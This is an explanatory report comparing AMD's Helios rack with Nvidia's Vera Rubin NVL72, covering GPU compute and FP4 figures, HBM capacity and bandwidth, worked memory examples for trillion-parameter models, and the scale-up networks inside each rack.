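# AMD's Helios rack and Nvidia's Vera Rubin: how the two compare and what customers could plan on

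## What a rack-scale AI system is, and the two systems compared here

A rack-scale AI system is a cabinet of processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling equipment that its maker designs and sells as one computer. GPUs (graphics processing units), which do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, account for most of its value. AMD's Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 each join 72 GPUs. AMD, an American chip company, launched Helios in San Francisco in July 2026 as its first rack-scale system and a direct rival to Vera Rubin. Nvidia is the dominant supplier of AI hardware.

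### Training, inference and the hardware they strain

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. The largest models have a trillion or more. During training, the computer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. At the launch, Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, put inference at roughly 60% of compute capacity, according to Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* (2026). The figure helps explain why AMD and Nvidia now advertise the cost of a token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes.

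Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can process them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. At every step the GPU has to fetch the parameters it needs from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so engineers at AMD describe decode as memory-bound.

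Serving many users at once helps because the system can fetch the parameters once for all of them. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far, and users can't share it unless their text overlaps. The cache grows with the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains that operations on the cache are becoming a bottleneck as contexts reach hundreds of thousands of tokens and sometimes millions.

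This is why the specification sheets devote so much space to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the GPU. HBM's capacity limits which models and how many conversations fit, and its speed limits how fast the GPU can write text.

The other common terms on those sheets are FP8 and FP4, number formats of 8 and 4 bits. A parameter takes one byte in FP8 and half a byte in FP4, so the shorter format saves memory and lets the chip do more operations per second, but it is less precise. Four bits can distinguish at most sixteen values, and chipmakers reduce the loss of precision by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor. A figure for peak performance, the most operations per second that a chip could do in theory, can therefore be interpreted only if the format is known. AMD rates a Helios rack at 2.9 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in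 FP4 and half that in FP8.

### Why eight GPUs stopped being enough

Before rack-scale systems, the usual building block was a server with eight GPUs. Fast links connected the GPUs to each other, and a slower network connected the server to other servers.

Memory was part of the problem, but traffic between GPUs was the stronger reason for the change. A trillion parameters in FP8 take up a terabyte, before counting the memory needed to handle users' requests, while eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, widely used in 2023, hold 640 GB between them. But FP4 halves the memory the parameters need, and the eight-GPU board in Nvidia's current generation holds 2.3 TB, so memory alone would not have forced the change.

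Many leading models use a design called mixture of experts. Some layers of these models contain many small networks, called "experts", instead of one large one, and a router picks a few experts for each token. Engineers spread the experts over several GPUs, a method known as expert parallelism. At each of these layers, every token must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and the coding-software company Cursor, cites earlier work in which these layers took more than half the running time of large-scale training.

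How fast a token moves between GPUs depends on the links connecting them. In the GB300 NVL72, the Nvidia rack that preceded Vera Rubin, a GPU reads its own HBM at 8 TB/s, according to Sul and colleagues. It exchanges data with another GPU in the rack at 900 GB/s in each direction and with a GPU outside the rack at 100 GB/s, so a token that leaves the rack crosses a link nine times slower than the links inside it.

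The fast links form the scale-up network, and the slow links form the scale-out network. AMD (2025) defines scale-up as tightly coupling hundreds of GPUs and scale-out as linking hundreds of thousands. A third network, the front end, connects the cluster to users, storage and applications. In an eight-GPU server, the scale-up network connects only those eight GPUs. A rack-scale system extends it to 72, and most of the other engineering follows from this change.

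Ignoring the boundary between racks can slow communication between GPUs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia language model, describes software that assigned work to GPUs without regard to which rack they were in. As a result, groups of experts were split across racks, and their traffic fell back from NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network, to slower InfiniBand. The fix was to keep each group inside one rack.

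A larger scale-up network speeds up inference at some batch sizes but not at others. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) compares 8 GPUs with 64 in the same NVL72 rack, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With 64, each GPU holds 6 experts per layer instead of 48, so it has fewer parameters to load. At 128 tokens per GPU, the time per layer fell 43%, from 182 to 103 microseconds. The advantage disappears at one token per GPU, because each GPU then uses about the same number of experts however many it holds. It also disappears at very large batches, where each GPU has the same amount of arithmetic to do either way. The value of the larger network therefore depends on the operator's traffic, whichever vendor makes the rack.

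Old software also doesn't automatically run faster on the new machines. In nearly half the configurations that Sul and colleagues tried on Nvidia's racks, a plain baseline made from standard libraries beat every specialised alternative they tested. Engineers had tuned most of those alternatives for small groups of GPUs on a slower network.

AMD and Nvidia sell whole racks because the parts are hard to get working together, though a customer could in principle buy GPUs and switches and connect them itself. The scale-up network of a Helios rack runs over thousands of copper connections, and AMD says the connectors, boards and cables have to behave identically across thousands of racks. With that many parts in one machine, some are always failing, and the design has to route around them. The GPUs also sit so close together that they need liquid cooling. "You have to design the rack as an integrated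 system," Su said at the launch. Nvidia still sells an eight-GPU version of Rubin, and a customer whose models fit in it may not need a rack-scale system.

### What is in each rack

Helios holds 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs in a rack twice the normal width, with 18 compute trays and 6 switch trays. Each compute tray has four MI455X GPUs and one EPYC "Venice" CPU, the general-purpose processor that prepares data and directs the GPUs' work. AMD's parts list gives "up to 256 cores" per CPU, which is the top of the Venice range, but the trays use a 96-core version, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026). The network cards come from Pensando, which AMD bought in 2022. Two or three "Vulcano" cards per GPU, at the customer's choice, carry traffic to other racks. One "Salina" data processing unit per tray manages the front-end network and takes over networking and security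 work from the CPU. The switch trays hold 12 switches, which let any GPU reach any other in a single hop over AMD's scale-up network, UALink over Ethernet (UALoE). Four cable cartridges at the back of the rack connect the trays, a metal busbar distributes power, and liquid removes most of the heat. AMD's open-source software stack, ROCm, lets programs use the GPUs, and separate AMD tools configure the switches and monitor power, temperature and faults.

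The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, or one CPU for every two GPUs, compared with one for every four in Helios. Each of the 72 GPUs is a package containing two compute dies. Nvidia designed the Vera CPU itself, with 88 Arm-compatible cores and a direct link to the GPUs that lets a program treat the memory of both as a single pool. Helios has a comparable link between each Venice CPU and its four GPUs. NVLink 6 switches form the NVL72's scale-up network. ConnectX-9 cards connect the rack to others through Nvidia's InfiniBand or Ethernet switches, and BlueField-4 data processing units handle security and infrastructure work. Programs use the GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's counterpart to ROCm, which is much less widely used. "Vera Rubin" is also the name of a product family. Nvidia's datasheet includes eight-GPU and four-GPU versions, and it describes pairing the NVL72 with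 separate racks of Groq inference chips, which a customer would have to add.

### How the two racks came about

Nvidia had a lead of more than two years. It announced the GB200 NVL72, with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, on 18 March 2024 and said that the platform "acts as a single GPU" (Nvidia, 2024). It introduced an eight-GPU Blackwell board on the same day. Nvidia promoted the rack mainly on speed, projecting that a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters would answer 30 times faster per GPU than on the H100 generation. This projection does not isolate the effect of joining 72 GPUs, because the Blackwell GPUs were new and used FP4, which the H100 lacks, and the comparison fixed a demanding response time.

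The GB300 NVL72 followed, and Vera Rubin uses the third generation of the same rack design. Nvidia calls its Blackwell rack "the first rack-scale architecture", but Google had already spent years linking its own accelerators into large pods, which Sul and colleagues put in the same class as the NVL72 and Helios.

AMD had competitive GPUs well before it could connect 72 of them. ServeTheHome traces Helios to the networking technology AMD gained by acquiring Pensando and the engineering it gained by later acquiring ZT Systems, a server maker. AMD (2025) previewed the rack at its Advancing AI event on 12 June, naming the MI400 series GPUs, the Venice CPU and the Vulcano network card as its parts.

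AMD used "rack-scale" loosely at the time, applying it that same day to racks of its existing MI350 GPUs, whose scale-up links join only eight GPUs at a time. Thirteen months later, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) called Helios the company's "first rack-scale AI solution". The later usage is better, and both machines compared here are rack-scale in that sense.

AMD first showed a Helios rack in public on 14 October 2025, as a static exhibit at the Open Compute Project's summit in San Jose (AMD, 2025). The project is an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, and the rack followed Open Rack Wide, a specification that Meta had contributed. In November AMD told financial analysts to expect Helios in the third quarter of 2026. It promoted the system again at the CES trade show in January (Tom's Hardware, *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*). AMD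 launched Helios at Advancing AI 2026, held in San Francisco on 22 and 23 July according to NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* (2026). It announced there that Helios was "now in production", but that phrase left much about deliveries unclear.

### How AMD presented Helios in July 2026

In its launch post, AMD (2026) presented Helios as an open, standards-based rack for training frontier models (the most capable of their day) and for large-scale inference. AMD compared it with the Vera Rubin NVL72 rather than the Blackwell racks that customers already had, which StorageNewsletter (2026) called "a direct shot at Nvidia's roadmap rather than its shipping product". AMD claimed an advantage in peak FP4 performance, memory and scale-out bandwidth, and up to 30% more tokens per dollar. According to AMD's footnotes, the hardware comparisons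 are calculations from published specifications, and the tokens-per-dollar figure is an estimate that includes projected prices. AMD did not report running the two racks side by side.

AMD pitches Helios largely as "open", a term that covers the rack's dimensions, the protocols of both networks and ROCm's source code. It describes Helios as a blueprint that customers can use in three ways: equipment makers can build their own versions, the largest cloud companies can adapt it to their buildings, and everyone else can buy a finished system from a partner. This could matter as much as speed to a company that wants to keep several suppliers, according to Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* (2026).

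AMD's promotion of Helios as open is in some tension with what Andrew Dieckman, who runs its data-centre GPU business, told ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), which is that with Helios "we provide all the components". Open standards govern how the parts connect, but customers can get the MI455X only from AMD. They have the clearest choice in network cards, since ServeTheHome also saw trays with standard slots that could take cards from Broadcom. Nvidia's rack is also open in some respects. It can scale out over Ethernet, and more than 80 companies support its design. The two systems differ in openness mainly in their software and in the network inside the rack, where Nvidia uses its own NVLink and AMD uses UALoE, which builds on shared standards.

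### What a buyer has to settle

Openness is worth paying for only if the machine is good, and the specification sheets can't be compared directly because AMD and Nvidia use different 4-bit formats and do not always count operations in the same way. How much more computing power and memory does a Helios rack offer when both systems are measured on the same basis? Can its networks, inside the rack and between racks, keep 72 GPUs supplied with data? Does the promise of up to 30% more tokens per dollar hold up once its assumptions about prices and workloads are examined?

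A buyer also needs to know whether AMD's ROCm software is ready to train a frontier model or serve one to millions of people, because the hardware earns nothing until the software is ready. The building must also have enough floor space, power and cooling water for a double-width rack.

The remaining questions are about timing. A buyer planning for 2026 or 2027 needs to know what AMD meant by "production" and how many racks had reached customers by the end of 2026. The largest orders are stated in gigawatts of electrical power, so buyers further back in the queue have to work out how many racks those orders represent and when AMD could deliver them.

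## Comparing the two racks on compute and memory

Helios and the Vera Rubin NVL72 both hold 72 GPUs, so any percentage gap between the GPUs is the same between the racks. The rest of the comparison takes more care because Nvidia publishes two FP4 figures for the same chip and lowered its memory speed figure three months after AMD made its claims.

The table's AMD figures come from AMD's white paper on the MI455X's architecture, and its Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's product page as of November 2026. A petaflop (PF) is a thousandth of an exaflop (EF). AMD rounds its advertised rack figures to 2.9 and 1.4 exaflops, 31 TB of memory and 1.7 PB/s of memory bandwidth. The table instead uses AMD's per-GPU figures multiplied by 72, which is slightly more exact.

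| | MI455X GPU | Rubin GPU | Helios rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | AMD against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4, dense | 40.3 PF | 35 PF | 2.90 EF | 2.52 EF | 15% ahead |
| Peak FP4, sparse | none published | 50 PF | none published | 3.60 EF | 19% behind, using AMD's dense figure |
| Peak FP8, dense | 20.1 PF | 17.5 PF | 1.45 EF | 1.26 EF | 15% ahead |
| HBM capacity | 432 GB | 288 GB | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 50% ahead |
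| HBM bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 1.68 PB/s | 1.40 PB/s | 21% ahead per GPU |

AMD leads in FP8, and the comparison is straightforward because Nvidia publishes only a dense figure for that format. AMD also leads by 26% in 16-bit arithmetic, which many training runs still use. But Nvidia leads in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation often needs. The Rubin GPU's 33 teraflops (trillion operations per second) are more than six times the 5 teraflops on AMD's specification page.

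### Which FP4 figure to use

AMD gets its claim of 15% more peak FP4 compute by comparing its 40.26 petaflops per GPU with Nvidia's 35. A footnote in AMD's launch post labels the comparison "NVFP4 Dense", after Nvidia's own 4-bit format. Some comparisons instead use the larger number on Nvidia's page, 50 petaflops, which puts AMD behind. XPU.pub's table, for example, lists 50 beside AMD's 40.26. *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (Amir, 2026) says AMD leads on compute only at the GPU level. This can't be right on a consistent basis, because both racks have 72 GPUs. The lead can disappear at the rack level only if the comparison switches from Nvidia's dense figure of 35 petaflops to its sparse figure of 50.

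Dense and sparse figures count operations differently. AI models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. A dense figure is for a chip that carries out every multiplication, including those where one number is zero. A sparse figure is for a chip that skips some of the multiplications by zero, and it includes the skipped ones in the count.

Nvidia has published sparse figures for several generations. Until Rubin, they depended on "2:4 structured sparsity", which doubled the advertised speed but required two of every four values to be zero. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), few programmers used it, because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate, especially in the shorter formats. AMD dropped the feature for FP4 and FP8 in its previous GPU, the MI355X, to save space on the chip. The MI455X has sparse figures for some 16-bit and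 8-bit integer formats but not for FP4 or FP8.

Rubin instead uses "adaptive compression", which removes zeros already in the data as it flows through and leaves the other values alone. Nvidia says that this preserves accuracy and that code written for Blackwell benefits automatically. The speed-up depends on the data, so a model whose numbers include many zeros could run at close to 50 petaflops, while one with few zeros would stay near 35. Chu and colleagues expect this method to be used more than the older one because programmers don't have to do anything. They also report that many engineers are sceptical, and think it "very possible" that the 50-petaflop figure is just marketing.

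For training, 35 petaflops is the right figure, and Nvidia labels it "NVFP4 Training". For inference, 50 is a ceiling that some models may approach. Rubin would match the MI455X at 40.3 petaflops, about a third of the way from 35 to 50. In the simplest case, where each skipped multiplication saves its full share of the time, Rubin would have to skip about 13% of its multiplications to get there. A buyer with a particular model in mind should measure this on a rented Rubin GPU before accepting either company's percentage. Without such a test, the dense figures are the better default, because both chips can in principle reach them whatever the data looks like. AMD's claim of a 15% lead is therefore fair, as long as it specifies dense compute.

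AMD's 15% advantage comes almost entirely from the MI455X having 32 more compute units than Rubin. Rubin has 224 units, each able to do 32,768 FP4 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, and Chu and colleagues put its clock at 2.38 GHz. Counting each step as two operations gives 35 petaflops. The MI455X has 256 units at up to 2.4 GHz, and its advertised peak implies the same 32,768 steps per unit per cycle.

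The two 4-bit formats also differ. AMD quotes its peak for MXFP4, an Open Compute Project standard. In its basic form, 32 numbers share one scaling factor, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and allows finer steps between scaling factors, so it tends to lose less precision. The MI455X narrows this difference by also supporting blocks of 16 and fractional scaling factors, and AMD says the finer scaling makes FP4 training practical. A customer moving a model from one rack to the other should still check its accuracy after conversion.

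### How AMD fits 50% more memory on a GPU

The MI455X has 50% more HBM than Rubin, as AMD claims. Both use 36 GB memory stacks, but the MI455X has twelve (432 GB) and Rubin has eight (288 GB).

Twelve stacks are hard to fit because each must sit right beside the die that controls it, and space along a die's edge is limited. The stacks have to be this close because each HBM4 interface is 2,048 bits wide, twice the width of the previous generation, and thousands of such fine wires can only run a very short distance.

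Nvidia builds Rubin around two compute dies, each about as large as a chip factory can print in one piece, with smaller dies handling some of the connections. AMD divides its GPU into more pieces, called chiplets, and stacks some of them. Eight small compute dies sit on top of two larger dies, four on each, and the larger dies hold the cache and the connections to memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The manufacturer, TSMC, attaches the compute dies to the lower dies by hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two chips directly and allows denser connections than older methods. Six HBM stacks sit beside each lower die, and another packaging technology, CoWoS-L, links the lower dies, the memory and two input-output dies side by side.

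With stacking, the arithmetic units and memory connections no longer have to share space on the same piece of silicon. Stacking also lets AMD use TSMC's newest 2-nanometre process only for the compute dies, where it helps most, and a 3-nanometre process for the rest. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, but Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly* notes that this small edge doesn't give Nvidia a clear advantage in computing power.

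The lower dies also carry 192 MB of level-2 cache, up from 32 MB in the MI355X. This small, very fast memory holds data that the GPU is about to reuse. It can deliver 54 TB/s, more than twice the bandwidth of the HBM. The MI455X can also send the result of one memory read to several compute units at once. Both features reduce how often the GPU has to access HBM, so the useful bandwidth can be higher than the specified figure.

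### Why the bandwidth lead grew from 6% to 21%

AMD's claim of 6% more HBM bandwidth was correct when AMD made it. Nvidia had announced 22 TB/s per GPU in January 2026, and AMD's figure is 23.3 TB/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported Nvidia's bandwidth per rack as a rounded 1.6 PB/s.

At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia had quietly lowered the bandwidth figures on its specification sheet. Memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU and from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s per rack, while memory capacity and computing power stayed the same, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Nvidia also lowered the speed of NVLink. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную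 способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) calls the new specifications final.

The cut follows from Rubin having only eight memory stacks. To reach 22 TB/s, each memory wire would have to carry nearly 11 gigabits per second. Chu and colleagues reported in February that Nvidia had asked for speeds well above the HBM4 standard to catch up with AMD, that memory makers were struggling to supply them, and that early shipments would probably run closer to 20 TB/s. That estimate was slightly high, but even at 19.2 TB/s, each wire carries about 9.4 gigabits per second. The MI455X needs only 7.6 because it has 50% more wires.

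AMD's bandwidth figure rose. Before the launch, Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* listed the MI455X at 19.6 TB/s, which would have put it behind Nvidia's original target. Comparisons from early 2026 therefore have the order reversed.

Nvidia made a deeper cut to the specifications of its eight-GPU Rubin board, which some customers might consider instead of a rack. PCWPlus lists memory falling from 2.3 TB to 2 TB and bandwidth from 176 TB/s to 130 TB/s.

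### Which figure matters for which work

How much these leads matter depends on what limits the workload. Dividing a GPU's arithmetic speed by its memory speed can help show this. In the time it takes to read one byte from HBM, the MI455X can do about 1,730 FP4 operations and Rubin about 1,820, using its dense figure. Work that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time because data arrives too slowly.

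Decode does far fewer operations per byte when the GPU serves one user. The GPU does one multiplication and one addition with each half-byte parameter, which is 4 operations per byte. Serving more users at once raises this number. In a model where every token uses every parameter, the MI455X would need about 430 users before arithmetic became the limit, and Rubin about 460. A mixture-of-experts model needs many more users, since each expert sees only some of the tokens. Because users have separate key-value caches (KV caches), memory bandwidth remains the limit for long conversations no matter how many users there are.

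Prefill, by contrast, depends mainly on compute. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, a 32,000-token prompt needs about 2 million billion operations, not counting the work of comparing tokens with each other. One MI455X would take 51 milliseconds at its peak. One Rubin GPU would take 59 milliseconds at its dense peak, or 41 if it could reach 50 petaflops. The dispute over the FP4 figure therefore matters most to operators whose users send long prompts and receive short answers.

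This distinction led Nvidia to plan a separate chip for prefill, Rubin CPX, with cheaper memory in place of HBM. Chu and colleagues explain that prefill leaves much of HBM's bandwidth unused. Nvidia later explored versions with HBM, partly because ordinary memory had become so expensive that avoiding HBM saved less. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic speed because it processes many tokens together, although the networks between GPUs can slow it down.

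The MI455X has more memory bandwidth per operation than its predecessor, the MI355X, in 16-bit arithmetic, where speed doubled and bandwidth rose 2.9 times. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* praises this increase as rare, but it does not extend to FP4 and FP8, where speed quadrupled. Operators who move to these shorter formats to save money will find the MI455X more limited by memory bandwidth than the MI355X was.

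### Fitting a trillion-parameter model

The example below shows what the memory figures mean in practice. It assumes a model the size of Kimi K2.5 and 128,000 tokens of stored conversation, the same sizes Nvidia uses for one of the projections on its product page. The other assumptions are illustrative.

At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. With one 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters, the total is about 560 GB. Either rack can hold this in its HBM and still have most of that memory free for conversations.

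The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design:

cache per token = layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

If the model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, each token needs 123 KB of cache, and a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 15.7 GB. Some models compress the cache heavily. If this one stored only 576 numbers per layer, the same conversation would need 4.4 GB.

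| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM left after loading the parameters | 30.5 TB | 20.2 TB |
| Conversations that fit, ordinary cache | 1,940 | 1,280 |
| Conversations that fit, compressed cache | 6,900 | 4,560 |
| Upper limit on tokens per second per user, with 1,000 conversations and ordinary cache | 103 | 85 |

These figures are upper limits. Software takes up some of the memory, and operators often keep extra copies of parts of a model. The speeds assume that the rack reads the whole cache and all the parameters for every new token, at full bandwidth and with no time spent on anything else. Models that use only part of the conversation for each token would run faster on both racks.

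Helios can hold about 51% more conversations than the NVL72. When both racks are full, with an ordinary cache, its total output is about 22% higher, which is roughly its lead in bandwidth. Helios needs 18.5 milliseconds to read all its memory once, so each of its 1,940 users gets at most 54 tokens per second. The NVL72 needs 15 milliseconds, so each of its 1,280 users gets at most 67. The extra capacity is most useful to an operator with many long conversations and users who can tolerate slower replies.

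Capacity matters more for larger models. A model with ten trillion parameters would take up 5.6 TB, leaving Helios with 69% more room for conversations than the NVL72. Capacity also matters when an operator splits a rack into small groups of GPUs. Two Rubin GPUs could just hold the trillion-parameter model, with 13 GB to spare, which is too little for even one ordinary 128,000-token conversation. Two MI455X GPUs could hold the model and 19 such conversations.

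Nvidia can partly make up for its smaller HBM capacity with the slower memory attached to its CPUs. An NVL72 can have up to 54 TB of CPU memory, compared with 18 TB in a Helios rack as AMD equips it. Including HBM, the NVL72 has up to 75 TB and Helios 49 TB. Nvidia's link between CPU and GPU is also about three and a half times faster, at 900 GB/s per GPU against AMD's 256 GB/s, counting both directions. CPU memory is too slow to hold a conversation's cache while the model is writing. But when a user pauses to read or an AI agent waits for another program to finish, the rack can move the cache out of HBM and bring it back later. For an operator with many idle conversations, this could cancel much of AMD's advantage.

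### How much the peak figures predict

The FP4 figures are peaks that no one reaches in practice, because they assume that every compute unit does useful work in every clock cycle at the highest clock speed. The clock speed also depends on the power setting the operator chooses. Chu and colleagues describe two standard settings for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts per GPU. The higher one raises the whole rack's power use by 20% but its performance by much less, so several large operators have preferred to run their GPUs at lower power. The choice of setting could narrow or widen a 15% difference between two chips.

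Measured results can also differ greatly from what peak figures suggest. According to Nvidia, the cloud company CoreWeave got ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt running DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin NVL72 as on a Grace Blackwell rack. Rubin's dense FP4 peak is only 3.5 times that of the GB200's GPU, and its memory bandwidth has risen by less. Each Rubin GPU also draws more power, so the peak per megawatt has risen by less than 3.5 times. Most of the reported gain must have come from other factors, such as the faster network, better software or the response speed at which CoreWeave made the comparison. Nvidia and CoreWeave both had reasons to publish a flattering result, but even a much smaller gain would have been hard to predict from the specification sheet.

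Some improvements don't appear in the peak figures. When a Blackwell GPU switches from one expert to another, it has to rewrite a small record of where the expert's parameters are, then wait before loading them. Rubin includes the new location in the load instruction. SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* says this speeds up decode when few users share the GPU. AMD has added a unit to the MI455X that moves blocks of data while the arithmetic continues, which should also help.

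A 15% lead in peak FP4 is too small to settle which rack will train or serve a given model faster, because differences in software could easily outweigh it. The 21% lead in bandwidth is a somewhat better guide to decode speed, though that also depends on software keeping the memory reads flowing. AMD's 50% lead in HBM capacity is the most dependable of the three, because a GPU with 432 GB has that much memory whatever software it runs.

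## Comparing the networks inside and between the racks

A GPU can reach its peak compute and memory figures only when it has the data it needs. When 72 GPUs share one model, getting that data to each GPU depends on the network. AMD and Nvidia launched their racks with the same internal bandwidth, 3.6 TB/s per GPU counting both directions. The racks differ in their switches and in their links to other racks.

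### What GPUs send each other

In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of a single layer. Each one holds a slice of the layer's parameters and multiplies the incoming tokens by that slice. In the usual arrangement, every GPU ends up with a partial sum for each number in the layer's output. The GPUs must then add their partial sums together and each receive the total before any can continue. This operation is called all-reduce, and a typical model needs two per layer. One slow link delays the whole group, so AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) stresses consistent speed as well as high bandwidth.

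Expert parallelism produces a different pattern because it sends tokens to the GPUs holding their experts and back. With many tokens in progress, nearly every GPU exchanges data with every other, which is called all-to-all traffic. The router picks the experts while the model runs, so software can't plan the traffic far ahead. If one expert is popular, its GPU receives more than its share of tokens and the other GPUs wait for it.

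Training adds another all-reduce. Each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model, processes different text and calculates gradients, which show how to correct each parameter. The all-reduce combines the gradients from all the groups before they update the model. These messages are large, so a microsecond of delay hardly matters, and software can send much of the data while the GPUs are still computing. Decode is much more sensitive to delay, because the GPUs exchange small messages at every layer for every new token.

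### From one MI455X to another

A program can send a block of data from a GPU in one tray to a GPU in another by writing to a memory address, because the receiving GPU has already made part of its HBM visible to the sender. Copying engines in the sending GPU split the block into pieces and spread them over the GPU's network interfaces. Programmers don't have to know how the rack is wired, and the arithmetic units can keep working during the transfer.

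Each MI455X has 18 of these interfaces inside its package, with a combined speed of 1.8 TB/s in each direction. An interface puts memory operations into Ethernet packets and can encrypt them. It can vary how many operations it packs together, trading bandwidth against delay, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The packet crosses a copper cable to one of the rack's 12 switches, which forwards it to the receiving GPU. There, another interface unpacks it and writes the data to HBM. For a read, the data comes back through a switch in the same way. The hardware resends lost packets.

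One hop is enough because every GPU has three links to each of the 12 switches. AMD's older eight-GPU servers connected the GPUs directly to each other, which gave each pair only a fraction of a GPU's total bandwidth. AMD says the switches let two GPUs use their full bandwidth to communicate with each other when needed. It estimates that a GPU loses about 3% of its scale-up bandwidth when one link fails, 8% when a switch fails and 17% when a whole switch tray fails. The copying engines reroute their traffic automatically after a failure.

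### From one Rubin GPU to another

With NVLink, too, a program can read and write another GPU's memory directly, and a message crosses one switch. Nvidia uses smaller switches and more of them. According to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), each switch gives every GPU 400 gigabits per second in each direction, so the rack needs 36 to reach the full rate.

Helios uses separate pairs of wires for sending and receiving, 10,368 pairs in total. Vera Rubin uses about five thousand, because both ends transmit on the same pair at the same time. Finn's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* explains that each end receives the sum of the two signals and subtracts its own to recover the other. The subtraction has to be accurate to within a fraction of ten picoseconds. Sending both ways on each pair let Nvidia double the speed of its previous rack without adding cables.

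| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up network | UALoE | NVLink 6 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per GPU, each direction | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s at launch |
| Scale-up bandwidth per rack, both directions | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s at launch |
| Scale-up switches | 12 | 36 |
| Switches between any two GPUs | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic in the switches | none in AMD's description | yes |
| Scale-out bandwidth per GPU, each direction | 200 or 300 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

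Nvidia's figures are qualified with "at launch" because the company lowered NVLink's speed in October, in the same revision that cut Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth. The two networks' published speeds were equal in July, but the revision put Helios ahead. The calculations below use NVLink's launch speed, so they slightly favor Nvidia.

### Switches that can add

Nvidia's main advantage inside the rack is that its switches can do arithmetic. In an ordinary all-reduce, GPUs pass partial sums among themselves, and each sends nearly twice as much data as the final result contains. With Nvidia's SHARP technology, each GPU sends its numbers to the switches once, and the switches add them and send the total back once. Finn says this halves the data each GPU moves. Each of the nine switch trays can do 14.4 trillion FP8 operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware.

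When eight GPUs use tensor parallelism to process a 32,000-token prompt, in a model with 60 layers and 7,168 two-byte numbers per token, each all-reduce produces 459 MB of results. Each GPU sends 803 MB if the switches do no arithmetic, which takes 446 microseconds at 1.8 TB/s. Arithmetic in the switches reduces this to 459 MB and 255 microseconds. With two all-reduces per layer, the whole prompt requires 54 milliseconds of communication without arithmetic in the switches and 31 milliseconds with it. If the model uses 32 billion parameters per token, the eight GPUs need only 6 or 7 milliseconds for the model's arithmetic at their peak speed, so the network would be the bottleneck on either rack.

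Operators can avoid much of this traffic by splitting the work differently, and software can hide some of it behind computation, so the real gain is usually smaller. Kurtis Bowman, chairman of the UALink Consortium, told Converge Digest that in-switch arithmetic gives a 15% to 20% benefit for certain workloads. Ahmad Danesh of Astera Labs, which is developing UALink switches, says in Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects* that many systems that could use the feature run with it turned off. Both men were promoting UALink, and Danesh had a reason to play the feature down because UALink's first version lacked it. A buyer who relies on tensor parallelism should test with the feature on and off.

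### Why the first Helios racks use Ethernet

UALink is meant to do the same job as NVLink, but with parts from several companies. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others formed the UALink group in 2024, and it published the first specification in April 2025. UALink lets one accelerator read and write another's memory in transactions of 64 to 256 bytes, with up to 1,024 accelerators in one network. It uses Ethernet's electrical signalling but not its packet format, so it needs its own switches. Finn writes that no one had shipped a UALink switch as of mid-2026.

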